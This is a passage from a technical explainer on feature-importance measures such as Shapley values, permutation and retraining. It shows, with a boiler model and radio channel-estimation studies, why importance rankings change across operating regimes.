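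An input's Shapley score also depends on how many copies of it there are. If there are k identical thermometers, each scores 4/k. With five, each would score 0.8 and the flow meter would rank first with a score of 1, although the steam output and the thermometers' total of 4 would be unchanged.

Another objection is that Shapley values give credit to inputs that add nothing to the others. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) simulated two inputs with a correlation of 0.6 and a target that depended on only one of them. SAGE gave both a positive score. For the best predictor, the irrelevant input gets 18% of the total, because it explains 36% of the variance alone and none once the other is present, and the Shapley value averages the two. They propose that an input should score zero exactly when it adds no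 information to the others. They also assume that no input is an exact function of the rest, so the engineer would have to merge her two thermometers first.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues acknowledge that whether to lower an input's score for information it shares with other inputs depends on the aim. For example, the number of rooms and the floor area of a house carry overlapping information. Someone looking for unique contributions would score both lower, but someone who only wants to predict the price may find both useful.

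*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) adds inputs in the same orders as the Shapley value but scores each input by its smallest contribution instead of its average. In the paper's example, X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and X₃ influences the target, with noise at each step. X₁ and X₂ are redundant once X₃ is known, but the Shapley values of the three inputs are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6, while their smallest contributions are 0, 0 and 1. The minimum is better at identifying inputs a model could do without, provided that an input that adds nothing to one set also adds nothing to any larger set. The two valves break this condition, and both would score zero. For the boiler, the minimum gives the same scores as removing one instrument at a time, so it also misses the thermometers.

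Experiments can help show whether Shapley values are worth the extra computation. Covert and colleagues drew several thousand random sets of inputs for each of five datasets and trained a new model on every set. They then measured the correlation between the models' performance and the total score of their inputs.

| Dataset | SAGE | Shuffling one input | Leave-one-out retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
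| Bank marketing | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.978 |
| Bicycle rentals | 0.982 | 0.980 | 0.965 |
| Credit quality | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.262 |
| Breast cancer genes | 0.861 | 0.858 | −0.037 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.487 | 0.486 | −0.454 |

Leave-one-out retraining failed on the gene and digit datasets, where removing a single gene or pixel hardly affects the performance of a retrained model. Ordinary shuffling did almost as well as SAGE on every dataset, so accounting for combinations brought little benefit on this test.

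### Different meanings of irrelevance

Shuffling and retraining can disagree about the same input, as they do over duplicate thermometers. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, explain such disagreements by asking what a score of zero would mean. Three of their definitions matter here:

| Kind of relevance | An input is irrelevant if |
|---|---|
| Functional | The model's output never depends on it |
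| Conditional statistical | It carries no information about the target beyond the other inputs |
| Risk-based | The best model of a given type predicts equally well without it |

In one of their examples, a model averages two identical inputs. Each input is statistically irrelevant given the other but still functionally relevant, because changing one alone from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

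Risk-based relevance also depends on the type of model. If the target and X₂ both equal X₁², X₂ adds no information beyond X₁. But a linear model can't compute X₁² from X₁, so it does worse without X₂, while a sufficiently flexible model would do equally well.

In a simulation with three pairs of near-identical inputs and twelve unrelated ones, shuffling gave the pairs high scores, while leave-one-out retraining gave their members scores so low that they were hard to tell from the unrelated inputs.

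Raskutti and colleagues also compared twelve methods on 461 tumour samples, 362 of them ductal and 99 lobular. They trained a random forest to tell the two types apart from 300 measurements of gene activity, microRNAs and proteins. The protein beta-catenin ranked high under integrated gradients, a functional method that adds up the output's response as the inputs move from a reference point to their actual values, and the predicted probability changed sharply with its level. But knockoffs, which test for conditional statistical relevance by comparing each input with a synthetic counterpart, did not find that beta-catenin added information to the other measurements. The microRNA MIMAT0000267 scored high under knockoffs, even though the forest's prediction barely changed with it. The protein E-cadherin had modest scores for both functional and statistical relevance.

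A biologist choosing which molecule to study next could therefore pick a different one depending on the method. However, the true relevance of these molecules is unknown, and the methods didn't all examine the same model. Leave-one-out retraining and SAGE, for instance, used a different type of tree model from the forest, so some of the disagreement may come from the models and not from the definitions. The contrast between functional and conditional relevance also accounted for only about 14% of the variation between the methods' scores, while about 80% reflected how widely each method spread importance over the measurements.

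MinShap gave all 300 measurements a score of zero. Many were strongly correlated with at least one other, so hardly any contributed in every combination.

### Cost

The amount of computation depends mainly on how many sets of inputs the analyst has to evaluate. One set requires N × K runs of the model, where N is the number of samples and K is the number of replacement values drawn for each sample. The table uses the radio receiver's 52 subcarriers as an example.

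| Summary | Sets to evaluate for d inputs | With 52 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one | d + 1 | 53 |
| Add one | d + 1 | 53 |
| Remove each of g groups | g + 1 | 14 for 13 groups |
| Shapley value, exact | 2^d | 4.5 quadrillion |
| Shapley value, m random orders | At most m(d − 1) + 2 | 5,102 for 100 orders |

Exact Shapley values therefore take too much computation for most models, although Covert and colleagues note that a special algorithm computes one version quickly for decision trees. Sampling random orders makes the computation manageable but adds random variation to the scores. The SAGE algorithm reduces the computation further by using each sampled order for a single data point instead of the whole dataset. In Covert and colleagues' experiments, getting the same values by averaging separate explanations of individual samples took 100 to 10,000 times as many model runs as SAGE.

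If removing an input means retraining the model without it, each set of inputs needs its own trained model. Exact Shapley values would require seven models for the boiler's three instruments and 1,023 for ten instruments.

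## Why the ranking depends on the operating regime

An input's score is an average over data collected under particular conditions, so it can change with the conditions even if the model stays the same. Reyero Lobo and colleagues write importance as ψ(j, P), a function of the input j and the data distribution P. For a linear model, short formulas show which properties of P matter.

Suppose the boiler model is f(X) = b₀ + b₁X₁ + … + b_dX_d, with the same weights in every regime. Let Rⱼ be the part of the target that the other inputs' terms leave over:

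Rⱼ = Y − b₀ − Σ_{k≠j} b_kX_k

The model's error is then Rⱼ − bⱼXⱼ, and the average of its square is

E[Rⱼ²] − 2bⱼE[RⱼXⱼ] + bⱼ²E[Xⱼ²]

Shuffling gives each hour a value of Xⱼ from another hour. The new values have the same distribution as the old ones, so the first and last terms don't change. But they are unrelated to Rⱼ, so E[RⱼXⱼ] becomes E[Rⱼ]E[Xⱼ]. The rise in error is

Sⱼ = 2bⱼCov(Rⱼ, Xⱼ)

where the covariance Cov is positive if two quantities tend to rise together. Fisher and colleagues prove the equivalent formula for their ratio score.

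The model fixes the weight bⱼ, but the covariance depends on the regime. If the model is right and its error is unrelated to the inputs, Rⱼ is bⱼXⱼ plus that error, and the score becomes 2bⱼ²Var(Xⱼ). *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre, 2013) extends this to models that sum a separate function fⱼ of each input, for which the score is 2Var(fⱼ(Xⱼ)).

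### Spread

Let the boiler's thermometer have a weight of 2 and its pressure gauge a weight of 1. At half load both readings have a standard deviation of 1. At full load the gauge's standard deviation is 3.

| Data | Thermometer | Pressure gauge |
|---|---|---|
| Half load | 8 | 2 |
| Full load | 8 | 18 |
| Equal mix of both, with equal means | 8 | 10 |

The ranking reverses at full load, although the model's response to one unit of pressure stays the same. Pressure varies more at full load, so the model loses more accuracy when it gets a pressure reading from the wrong hour. In the mixed data, the pressure gauge ranks slightly higher, which describes neither load well.

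Adding noise of a fixed variance σ² removes the dependence on spread, because it raises the error by 4σ² for the thermometer and σ² for the gauge in every regime. The dependence returns if the noise is proportional to each input's standard deviation within the regime.

Some statisticians want a score that doesn't depend on spread. Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe a rule by Verdinelli and Wasserman under which an input's score in a linear model should equal bⱼ². For a fixed model, this ranking would be the same at every load. The engineer could use it to see which instrument does more harm if it is off by one unit, but not which one would do more harm if she lost it at full load.

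### Pooled rankings

Pooling data from regimes with different means can make an input rank first even if it ranks last within every regime. By the law of total variance, the variance of the pooled data is the average variance within the regimes plus the variance of the regime means. If there are two regimes and a share p of the data comes from full load, the second term is p(1 − p) times the squared difference between the two means.

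Suppose both instruments' readings have a standard deviation of 1 at half load and at full load, so the scores are 8 and 2 at both loads. The average temperature is the same at both loads, but the average pressure differs by 6 units, and the model's predictions are correct at both.

| Share of hours at full load | Thermometer, pooled | Pressure gauge, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 5.4 |
| 20% | 8 | 13.5 |
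| 50% | 8 | 20 |

The gauge ranks first when full load makes up between about 9% and 91% of the hours. Two plants with identical boilers and models could therefore get opposite rankings if they run different schedules.

The extra score appears because shuffling the pooled data gives some half-load hours a full-load pressure. This score measures how much the model relies on the gauge to tell the loads apart. An engineer may want to know this, but it is different from how much the model relies on pressure within a load. If she shuffles only within each load and then averages the results, the scores stay at 8 and 2 for any schedule.

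*Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) defines a within-group Shapley score by averaging over the data of one subpopulation instead of the whole population. The score still uses the best predictors for the whole population, so it describes fixed models in one regime. Training the best predictors for the subpopulation could give a different ranking.

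### Fixed replacement values

Overwriting an input with a constant c makes the score depend on the input's mean as well as its spread. If the model is right, the overwriting changes the prediction by bⱼ(c − Xⱼ), and the average squared error rises by

bⱼ²[Var(Xⱼ) + (μⱼ − c)²]

where μⱼ is the mean of Xⱼ in the regime. When c equals the mean, this is half the score from shuffling. At half load, with each instrument's own mean as the constant, the thermometer scores 4 and the gauge 1. If the average pressure then moves by 3 units and the constant stays where it was, the gauge's score rises to 10 and it ranks first. Shuffling within the new regime would still give 8 and 2.

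The second term can be much larger than the first. In the earlier example, the global mean temperature was 230 degrees and the full-load mean was 310. If the full-load readings have a standard deviation of 10, the variance is 100 and the squared distance between the two means is 6,400. Over 98% of the thermometer's score would then come from the choice of constant.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call the two effects deletion, the loss of the input's information, and spoofing, the harm from a replacement value that misleads the model. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant replacement that gives the lowest loss. In a correctly specified linear model, that constant is the input's mean.

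In neural networks, the mean can be much worse than the best constant. Li and Janson replaced the outputs of internal parts of GPT-2 small, an early language model, while it completed sentences with one of two names. For the median part, the best constant raised the loss 33% as much as the mean did, 18% as much as values from other sentences and 11% as much as zero. In image classifiers, though, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found zero much less damaging than the mean. Both experiments altered internal values rather than inputs, but they show that the mean isn't always the least damaging constant in a nonlinear model.

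Recomputing the constant for each regime removes the effect of a shifted mean. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* with a network that reads handwritten digits. They subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network so that its predictions stayed the same. Integrated gradients changed when the reference image was all zeros, but not when it used the darkest value in the shifted data. When the shift had a checkerboard pattern, they changed even with the darkest value as the reference, because one number can't account for a shift that varies across the image. A separate mean for each pixel would have accounted for both shifts.

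Replacing readings with a constant can also lower the error by accident. Suppose a model with a weight of 1 on pressure predicts 2 units too high on average at full load, and the constant is 3 units below the mean pressure there. Replacing the gauge's readings with the constant changes the average error from 2 units too high to 1 unit too low, which lowers the squared error by 3. If the pressure readings have a variance of 1, losing their variation adds 1, so the gauge's score is −2. Shuffling within full load would give it a score of 2, because a constant error doesn't affect the covariance.

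### A changed relation with the target

So far, the model's slopes have matched the true ones. Suppose the true slope for input j is aⱼ in a new regime, while the fixed model still uses bⱼ. If the inputs are independent, shuffling input j gives a score of 2bⱼaⱼVar(Xⱼ). The table shows the thermometer's scores for bⱼ = 2 and Var(Xⱼ) = 1.

| True slope | Shuffle | Replace with the mean | Retrain without the input | Squared change in output after shuffling |
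|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | −0.8 | 0.64 | 8 |
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 8 |
| −1 | −4 | −8 | 1 | 8 |

The last column is constant because it doesn't involve the target. If an input falls in the loss-based ranking while its output-based scores stay the same, the model is using the input as before, but the relation between the input and the target has changed.

In the second row, the thermometer scores positive under shuffling and negative under mean replacement. The model responds to temperature more than twice as strongly as it should, so replacing every reading with the mean lowers the error. Shuffling raises the error because the model responds just as strongly to temperatures from the wrong hours. The positive score therefore shows that the model predicts better with correct readings than with shuffled ones, even though it would predict better still if it ignored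 temperature.

In the last row, the relation has reversed, so the model predicts better with scrambled temperature readings than with correct ones. Temperature would still be useful to a retrained model, which could learn the new slope. A score slightly below zero is weak evidence of a reversal because it may be due to chance.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that, for squared error and the best possible model, the conditional permutation score is exactly twice the retraining score. The inputs here are independent, so ordinary and conditional permutation give the same result, and only the first row shows the factor of two. The engineer can use this ratio as a test. If it is far from two with plenty of data, the fixed model is probably no longer the best one for that regime.

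When inputs are correlated, a changed relation for one can alter another's score:

Sⱼ = 2bⱼ[aⱼVar(Xⱼ) + Σ_{k≠j}(a_k − b_k)Cov(X_k, Xⱼ)]

If the thermometer and gauge have weights of 2 and 1, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, changing the true slope for pressure from 1 to −1 lowers the gauge's score from 2 to −2. The thermometer's score also falls, from 8 to 1.6, although the target responds to temperature as before. High temperatures tend to occur with high pressures, where the model's predictions are now too high, and a correct high temperature reading raises them further. A fall in an instrument's score therefore does not show that its own relation with the target has changed.

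An analyst can test whether the relation between inputs and outcome has changed without computing attribution scores. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, studied card transactions from a training period and four later periods. He trained a classifier to tell later transactions from earlier ones, first from their inputs alone and then with the fraud label added. If the relation between inputs and fraud had changed, the label should have improved accuracy. Accuracy was between 0.68 and 0.70 with or without the label, and between 54% and 70% of the 376 inputs had significantly different distributions in the later periods. He concluded that the inputs had shifted but their relation to fraud hadn't detectably changed. The test may be insensitive here, because only 3% to 4% of the later transactions were fraudulent, so the label could improve accuracy only slightly.

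### Noisy sensors in fixed and adapted models

Retraining matters most when a sensor becomes less reliable. Suppose two thermometers measure the same temperature T, each with independent noise, and the model estimates T by averaging their readings. T has a variance of 10. At half load, the noise variance of both thermometers is 1. At full load, it is still 1 for the first but 4 for the second.

In the fixed model, each thermometer has a weight of 0.5. Its shuffling score is 2 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) × 10 = 5 at both loads. The noise variance doesn't appear in this calculation. At full load, the extra noise raises the error by 0.75 both before shuffling (from 0.5 to 1.25) and after it (from 5.5 to 6.25), because a shuffled reading contains as much noise as a correct one, so the difference is still 5.

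An adapted model can give the better thermometer more weight. If it uses only the two readings and no prior knowledge of the usual temperature, the best weights are inversely proportional to the noise variance, which makes them 0.8 and 0.2 at full load. Its error is then 0.8. The error rises to 4 if the model loses the first thermometer and has to use the second alone, but only to 1 if it loses the second.

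| Model and removal | First thermometer | Second thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, half load, shuffle | 5 | 5 |
| Fixed, full load, shuffle | 5 | 5 |
| Fixed, full load, replace with the mean | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Adapted, full load, shuffle | 12.8 | 0.8 |
| Adapted, full load, refit without the thermometer | 3.2 | 0.2 |

The tie in the second row correctly describes the fixed model, which still relies equally on both thermometers, but the two are not equally useful at full load. If the engineer disconnected the second thermometer and gave the first its full weight, the model's error would fall from 1.25 to 1. Replacing a thermometer's readings with their mean reveals some of this difference, because it removes the thermometer's noise along with its signal.

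Wolock and colleagues distinguish extrinsic importance, which is how much a given model relies on an input, from intrinsic importance, which is the input's potential for predicting the target. They note that permutation importance is usually extrinsic but becomes intrinsic if the analyst shuffles the inputs of the best possible predictor.

An analyst can separate a change in the data from a change in the model by running the original and retrained models on the same data. Ozechi trained one model on the early transactions and another on each later period, with the same settings and preprocessing. Comparing the first model across periods shows the effect of drift, and comparing two models within one period shows the effect of retraining. His removal method complicates these comparisons because it replaced the top-ranked inputs with their medians from the training period. As the data drift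 away from those medians, the same inputs can appear to matter more, even for the unchanged model.

An adapted model may also be a poor guide to a regime with little data. *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (2026) explains why two estimation procedures that agree given unlimited data can disagree in practice. The trained models may be far from the best possible ones, or the model without the input may approach its best form at a different rate from the full model. These problems are worst with many inputs and a modest number of samples, as in many rare regimes such as a boiler's emergency shutdown.

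### Interactions and switching

In a linear model that is right, a change in one input's distribution doesn't affect another's score from shuffling. This isn't true if the model multiplies inputs. The heat that water carries is proportional to its flow F times its rise in temperature D. Suppose the model computes F × D correctly and the two inputs are independent within each regime. Shuffling the flow then raises the squared error by

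2Var(F)[Var(D) + mean(D)²]

and the formula for D has the two inputs exchanged. Let both variances be 1 at both loads.

| Regime | Mean flow | Mean temperature rise | Score of flow | Score of temperature rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half load | 2 | 5 | 52 | 10 |
| Full load | 5 | 2 | 10 | 52 |

The ranking reverses even though the relation and the variances are the same, because an error of one unit in the flow matters more when each unit carries more heat. The engineer can check for this effect by grouping the hours by temperature rise and computing the score of flow within each group. These scores are harder to interpret when the inputs are correlated, because interactions also worsen the errors from extrapolation, according to Molnar and colleagues.

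The ranking can reverse completely in a model that switches between inputs. Suppose a valve connects a pipe to one of two boilers, and the model predicts the pipe's temperature from the valve position and a thermometer in each boiler. The boilers' temperatures vary independently, with the same mean and a variance of 1, and each boiler supplies the pipe half the time.

| Data | Thermometer 1 | Thermometer 2 | Valve position |
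|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler 1 connected | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Boiler 2 connected | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Pooled | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The pooled ranking is a three-way tie that occurs in neither regime. The valve position scores zero within each regime because it is constant there, so shuffling does not change it. An engineer who looked only at rankings within regimes might remove it, and the model would then use the wrong thermometer half the time. Pooled shuffling is better for finding inputs that identify the regime.

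A model can also switch which input it depends on without an explicit indicator. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, discuss a network that outputs the smaller of two inputs. A boiler limited by either its fuel or its water supply behaves this way. If the fuel supply varies between 1 and 2 and the water supply between 3 and 4, shuffling the water readings never affects the prediction. If the two ranges were exchanged in a dry season, only water would matter. Shuffling within a season therefore shows which supply is the limit at the time. Replacing either input with zero shows only that the boiler needs both, because the prediction falls to zero in both seasons and the two inputs always tie.

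### Saturation and redundancy

An input can score zero because the output has reached a limit. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network whose output is the sum of two inputs, up to a maximum of 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 leaves the output at 1, so each scores zero. When only one input is 1, setting it to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

The measured effect of removing an input can depend on operating conditions, as with two leak detectors connected to one alarm. A large leak triggers both detectors, so removing one makes no difference. A small leak may trigger only the nearer detector, and removing it silences the alarm. An engineer can detect the redundancy during large leaks by removing both detectors together, which silences the alarm. Shrikumar and colleagues instead compare each input with a reference value and divide the total change in output among the inputs,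 so both detectors get credit, but the result depends on the reference.

Saturation with a single input follows from Gregorutti and colleagues' formula, since a curve that is flat over the readings in a regime has no variance there. Under the same formula, moving the mean can change the score even if the analyst shuffles within a regime. If the curve is x² and the readings follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, the score is 4 when the mean is 0 and 76 when the mean is 3, because the curve is steeper there.

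Inputs can also be redundant in only one regime. In a fixed linear model with the right slopes, this redundancy affects conditional permutation scores but not ordinary shuffling scores. In the earlier example with weights of 1, 1 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.9 between the first two inputs, conditional permutation gave scores of 0.38, 0.38 and 0.5. If those two inputs were independent in another regime, the scores there would be 2, 2 and 0.5, and the third input would fall from first place to last without any change in the model.

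Retraining can produce a similar reversal with ordinary shuffling. Gregorutti and colleagues consider three inputs, each with a variance of 1. The first two have the same covariance with the target and a correlation of c with each other, and the third is independent of both. Suppose the covariances with the target are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. When c is 0, the best linear model uses these as its weights, and the scores are 0.72, 0.72 and 0.5. When c is 0.5, the weights of the first two fall to 0.6/(1 + c) = 0.4 and their scores to 0.32. The third input ranks first whenever c exceeds 0.2. Either of the first two would still predict the target better than the third if used alone, but the retrained model divides their shared information between them.

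### High overall error

In some regimes the model predicts so badly that the ranking means little. *Permutation feature importance*, a page in the documentation of the software library scikit-learn, warns that inputs with low scores in a bad model could be very important in a good one.

In the first, the target no longer follows the inputs. The true slopes aⱼ and all the scores approach zero, but the model still uses the inputs. In an extreme case, Molnar and colleagues trained a model on 20 inputs and a target unrelated to any of them. Because there was little data, the model learned accidental patterns. On new data, shuffling ranked every input as irrelevant, but the output-based SHAP values showed which inputs the model was using.

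In the second case, the relation is intact but something else disturbs the target, such as a faulty steam meter that adds random errors. The expected differences in squared error don't change, but the ratios of perturbed to original error shrink towards 1. If perturbing the thermometer adds 8 to the squared error and perturbing the gauge adds 2, the ratios are 9 and 3 when the original error is 1, but 1.08 and 1.02 when it is 100.

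The random errors also make the scores less precise. For independent, normally distributed inputs and 100 hours of data, the gap of 6 between the two scores has a standard error of about 1.3 when the original error is 1, and about 6.4 when it is 100. With the larger error, the gauge would score higher than the thermometer roughly one time in six. A different order in a noisy regime may therefore be due to sampling chance, even if the model, the inputs and their true effects are all the same.

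### Separating the causes

Several of these causes can occur together. A boiler at full load may have a wider range of pressure readings, a shifted mean temperature and a noisier sensor. Each comparison in the table changes one cause and keeps the rest the same.

| What changes | Cause | Sign in the data | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Different spread | The input's variance differs between regimes | Shuffling against adding the same amount of noise in each regime |
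| Data | Mixed regimes | The input's regime means are far apart | Shuffling the pooled data against shuffling within each regime |
| Data | Changed relation with the target | The fitted slopes differ, or a score is clearly negative | Loss-based against output-based scores of the fixed model |
| Data | Changed correlation between inputs | Two inputs move together in only one regime | Ordinary against conditional permutation |
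| Data | Interaction | The score varies with the level of another input | Scores within groups of samples that have similar values of the other input |
| Data | Switching | An input is constant within each regime but differs between them | Shuffling across regimes against shuffling within them |
| Data | Saturation | The output stays at a limit when one input changes | Removing inputs singly against removing them together |
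| Data | High overall error | The scores are small compared with the error | The same calculation on fresh samples from the same regime |
| Model | Adaptation to a noisier sensor | Sensors of the same quantity disagree more | Fixed against adapted model on the same data |
| Model | Chance in training | Models trained on the same regime rank inputs differently | Several training runs within one regime |
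| Removal | Distance from the replacement value | The regime mean is far from the constant | The global mean against the regime mean as the constant |

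## Evidence from radio receivers

Radio receivers are well suited to studying how rankings change, because engineers can simulate them and set each operating condition exactly. They can raise the noise or the vehicle speed and leave everything else the same. The simulation also records how the channel distorted the signal, so engineers can calculate the error of every estimate.

### Estimating a radio channel

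A radio signal reaches a car along several paths, directly and by reflection from walls and other vehicles. The copies arrive at slightly different times, so they strengthen each other at some frequencies and cancel at others. The IEEE 802.11p standard for vehicles spreads the signal over 52 subcarriers, and the channel changes the strength and phase of each one. On subcarrier k, the receiver gets

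Y[k] = H[k]X[k] + noise

where X[k] is the transmitted symbol and H[k] is the effect of the channel. The receiver has to estimate H[k] to recover X[k].

Four of the 52 subcarriers are pilots, which carry symbols the receiver already has, so it can estimate H[k] by dividing Y[k] by X[k]. The other 48 carry data, so the receiver must first divide Y[k] by its previous channel estimate and pick the nearest symbol the transmitter could have sent. Suppose the channel multiplies the signal by 0.8 and the transmitter sends +1. If the receiver picks +1, its new channel estimate is 0.8 plus noise. If it picks −1, the estimate is about −0.8, and this error can make it pick the wrong symbol next time.

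In the receiver that Gizzini and colleagues studied, spectral temporal averaging (STA) smooths these estimates by averaging each one with two neighbours on either side, then averaging the result with the previous estimate. Even the input at a pilot position therefore contains some information from data subcarriers. A network with three hidden layers of 15 neurons corrects the smoothed estimates.

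Four conditions define the regimes:

| Condition | Meaning | Effect on the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Signal power relative to noise, where 10 decibels (dB) is a factor of ten | More noise makes all of them less reliable |
| Frequency selectivity | How much the channel differs between subcarriers | Higher selectivity makes neighbours less alike |
| Doppler shift | How quickly the channel changes as vehicles move | A larger shift makes old estimates outdated sooner |
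| Modulation | The number of possible symbols: 4 for QPSK, 16 for 16QAM, 64 for 64QAM | More symbols lead to more wrong guesses on data subcarriers |

Gizzini and colleagues used an expressway as the low-selectivity channel, where the last reflection arrives 302 nanoseconds late. For the high-selectivity channel, they used an expressway with a wall alongside, where the delay reaches 701 nanoseconds.

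### Learned noise masks

Their method, XAI-CHEST, comes from medical imaging. Koker, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2021), in *U-Noise*, studied a network that outlines the pancreas in CT scans. They trained a second network to find how much noise each pixel tolerates before the outline gets worse. Training it took about five hours, but it then needed only 3 milliseconds per scan, compared with 201 seconds for occlusion. Gizzini, Medjahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Explainable AI for Channel Estimation in Wireless Communications*, adapted the idea to radio with thresholds chosen by hand. The 2024 version works as follows:

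1. Train the channel estimator on all 52 subcarriers and freeze it.
2. Give the same inputs to a second network, which outputs a noise weight b between 0 and 1 for each.
3. Multiply each weight by a random number from a standard normal distribution, add the result to the input, and run the frozen estimator.
4. Train the second network to make the weights large while keeping the estimator's error small.
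5. Average the weights for the real and imaginary parts of each subcarrier.
6. Count the subcarriers with weights below a threshold as relevant.

In step 4, the second network minimises

mean squared error − λ × (average of log bⱼ)

where λ sets the balance between the two aims. The logarithm of a small weight is strongly negative, so the second network keeps a weight small only if more noise on that input would noticeably raise the error.

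In a linear model, the noise on an input with coefficient βⱼ adds βⱼ²bⱼ² to the squared error. With n inputs, the best weight is

bⱼ = √(λ/2n) / |βⱼ|

or 1 if this is larger. Doubling the coefficient halves the tolerated noise. As with noise of a fixed variance, the input's spread plays no part, so a frozen linear model would get the same mask in every regime.

The receiver's network is nonlinear. Gizzini and colleagues trained a new one for each channel and modulation, so their results describe models adapted to those conditions. The mask network can also add errors. Koker and colleagues concluded that the largest mask network they tried had learned a suboptimal order of pixels.

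Gizzini and colleagues chose the threshold by testing values from 0.1 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1. For each value, they trained a new estimator on only the relevant subcarriers. They kept the threshold that gave the lowest bit error rate, which is the share of bits the receiver gets wrong. This procedure tests how well a retrained network performs with the selected inputs, whereas the mask describes the frozen network.

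### How many subcarriers each condition needs

With high selectivity, the best set contained 28 of the 52 subcarriers for QPSK, 20 for 16QAM and 11 for 64QAM. With low selectivity, the four pilots were enough for all three modulations.

Gizzini and colleagues give different reasons for the small sets. When selectivity is low, the channel varies smoothly across the subcarriers, so four reliable estimates describe it well and the data subcarriers are redundant. With high selectivity and 64QAM, the data subcarriers would be useful if their estimates were accurate, but the receiver misidentifies so many symbols that the network does better without most of these subcarriers.

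The pilots mattered most in both channels. An estimator trained on the 48 data subcarriers without the pilots made more bit errors than one trained on all 52. An estimator trained on the four pilots alone did about as well as one trained on the full set when selectivity was high, and better when it was low. With low selectivity, a smaller network with one hidden layer of ten neurons could also match the original estimator's bit error rate with a third of the computation.

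The best set also depends on how the receiver prepares the inputs. TRFI, an alternative to STA, identifies unreliable subcarriers and interpolates their values from the reliable ones. With high selectivity and QPSK, the network needed 16 subcarriers after TRFI and 28 after STA. Gizzini and colleagues attribute this difference to TRFI's more accurate estimates. The channel and modulation were the same in both cases, so changing the preprocessing can change the number of subcarriers needed as much as changing the modulation can.

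These counts are coarse because the search tried only eight thresholds. They also don't show which subcarriers were in the set. In the 2023 experiments, which used urban channels, the relevant subcarriers lay where the channel changed sharply from one frequency to the next. Those positions differ between channels, so two sets of the same size may have few data subcarriers in common.

### Training noise and amplifier distortion

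Gizzini and colleagues normally trained their estimators at a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB, but they also trained some at lower ratios, using QPSK and the low-selectivity channel. At 0 to 5 dB, the pilots had a noise weight of 0.2, and the weights of the other subcarriers were spread over the whole range. At 10 dB, the weights of two pilots fell to 0.1. As the training ratio rose further, the weights of more data subcarriers moved towards 1, so the pilots stood out more clearly.

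Averaging many noisy estimates reduces the noise, which is probably why the data subcarriers are useful when every estimate is poor. With little noise and a smooth channel, the pilots are enough. Estimators trained at high signal-to-noise ratios had clearer rankings and also made fewer errors when tested at low ratios.

Power amplifiers distort the strongest parts of a signal when they run close to their limit. With this distortion, high selectivity and QPSK, only two of the four pilots received the lowest noise weight, yet the best set barely shrank, from 28 subcarriers to 27. The ranking of the pilots can therefore change while the number of selected inputs stays nearly the same.

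Experiments with amplifier distortion have another weakness if they send the same pilot symbols in every frame. In *Fixed pilot sequences can overstate the gains of learned MIMO-OFDM receivers*, Tasin and Al-Imran (2026) point out that the pilots pass through the amplifier too, so the distortion adds the same error each time and a network can learn to cancel it. They trained a neural receiver on one pilot sequence. At 30 dB, its measured gain was 45 percentage points higher on that sequence than on 32 new ones. The gap was still 14 points after nine times as much training, but disappeared when they trained with random pilots. An input ranking from a simulation with fixed pilots could therefore be specific to those symbols. Repeating the ranking with new sequences would test this.

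### The attribution method can reverse the trend

*X-REFINE* (Gizzini and Medjahdi, 2026) examined the same STA estimator with layer-wise relevance propagation, which doesn't perturb the inputs. This method works backwards from the network's output, dividing each neuron's score among the neurons that feed it in proportion to their contributions. X-REFINE selected only the pilots when selectivity was low. When selectivity was high, it selected 22 subcarriers for QPSK and 12 for 64QAM. The number of subcarriers with a score of zero rose from 16 for QPSK to 31 for 64QAM.

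Gizzini and Medjahdi compute their scores from the output without using the true channel, so a negative score doesn't by itself show that a subcarrier makes the estimate worse, though they describe such subcarriers as harmful.

*X-RACE* (Gizzini and Medjahdi, 2026) again uses learned noise masks, this time for an LSTM, a network whose internal memory carries information from one symbol to the next. A second network adds noise to the inputs and the memory at once, and an input's relevance is 1 minus its average noise weight. With QPSK, X-RACE kept 5 subcarriers and 37 of the LSTM's 52 memory units when selectivity was low, and 33 subcarriers and 42 memory units when it was high. The pilots scored 0.9 in both cases.

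For comparison, both studies used LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a network's responses to altered inputs, and a version of SHAP.

| Estimator | Method | Low selectivity, QPSK | High selectivity, QPSK | High selectivity, 64QAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network | XAI-CHEST (2024) | 4 | 28 | 11 |
| Three-layer network | X-REFINE | 4 | 22 | 12 |
| Three-layer network | DeepSHAP | 4 | 42 | 34 |
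| Three-layer network | LIME | 4 | 30 | 40 |
| LSTM | X-RACE | 5 | 33 | 4 |
| LSTM | SHAP | 14 | 11 | 4 |
| LSTM | LIME | 5 | 8 | 4 |

The counts for DeepSHAP and for LIME on the three-layer network are calculated from the savings in computation that Gizzini and Medjahdi report. By their formula, the full network needs 7,289 operations and each dropped subcarrier saves 60, so LIME's saving of 18.11% for QPSK means it dropped 22 subcarriers. The same calculation for their rerun of XAI-CHEST gives 22 subcarriers for QPSK and 12 for 64QAM, compared with the 28 and 11 reported in 2024. A difference of a few subcarriers between two methods may therefore mean little.

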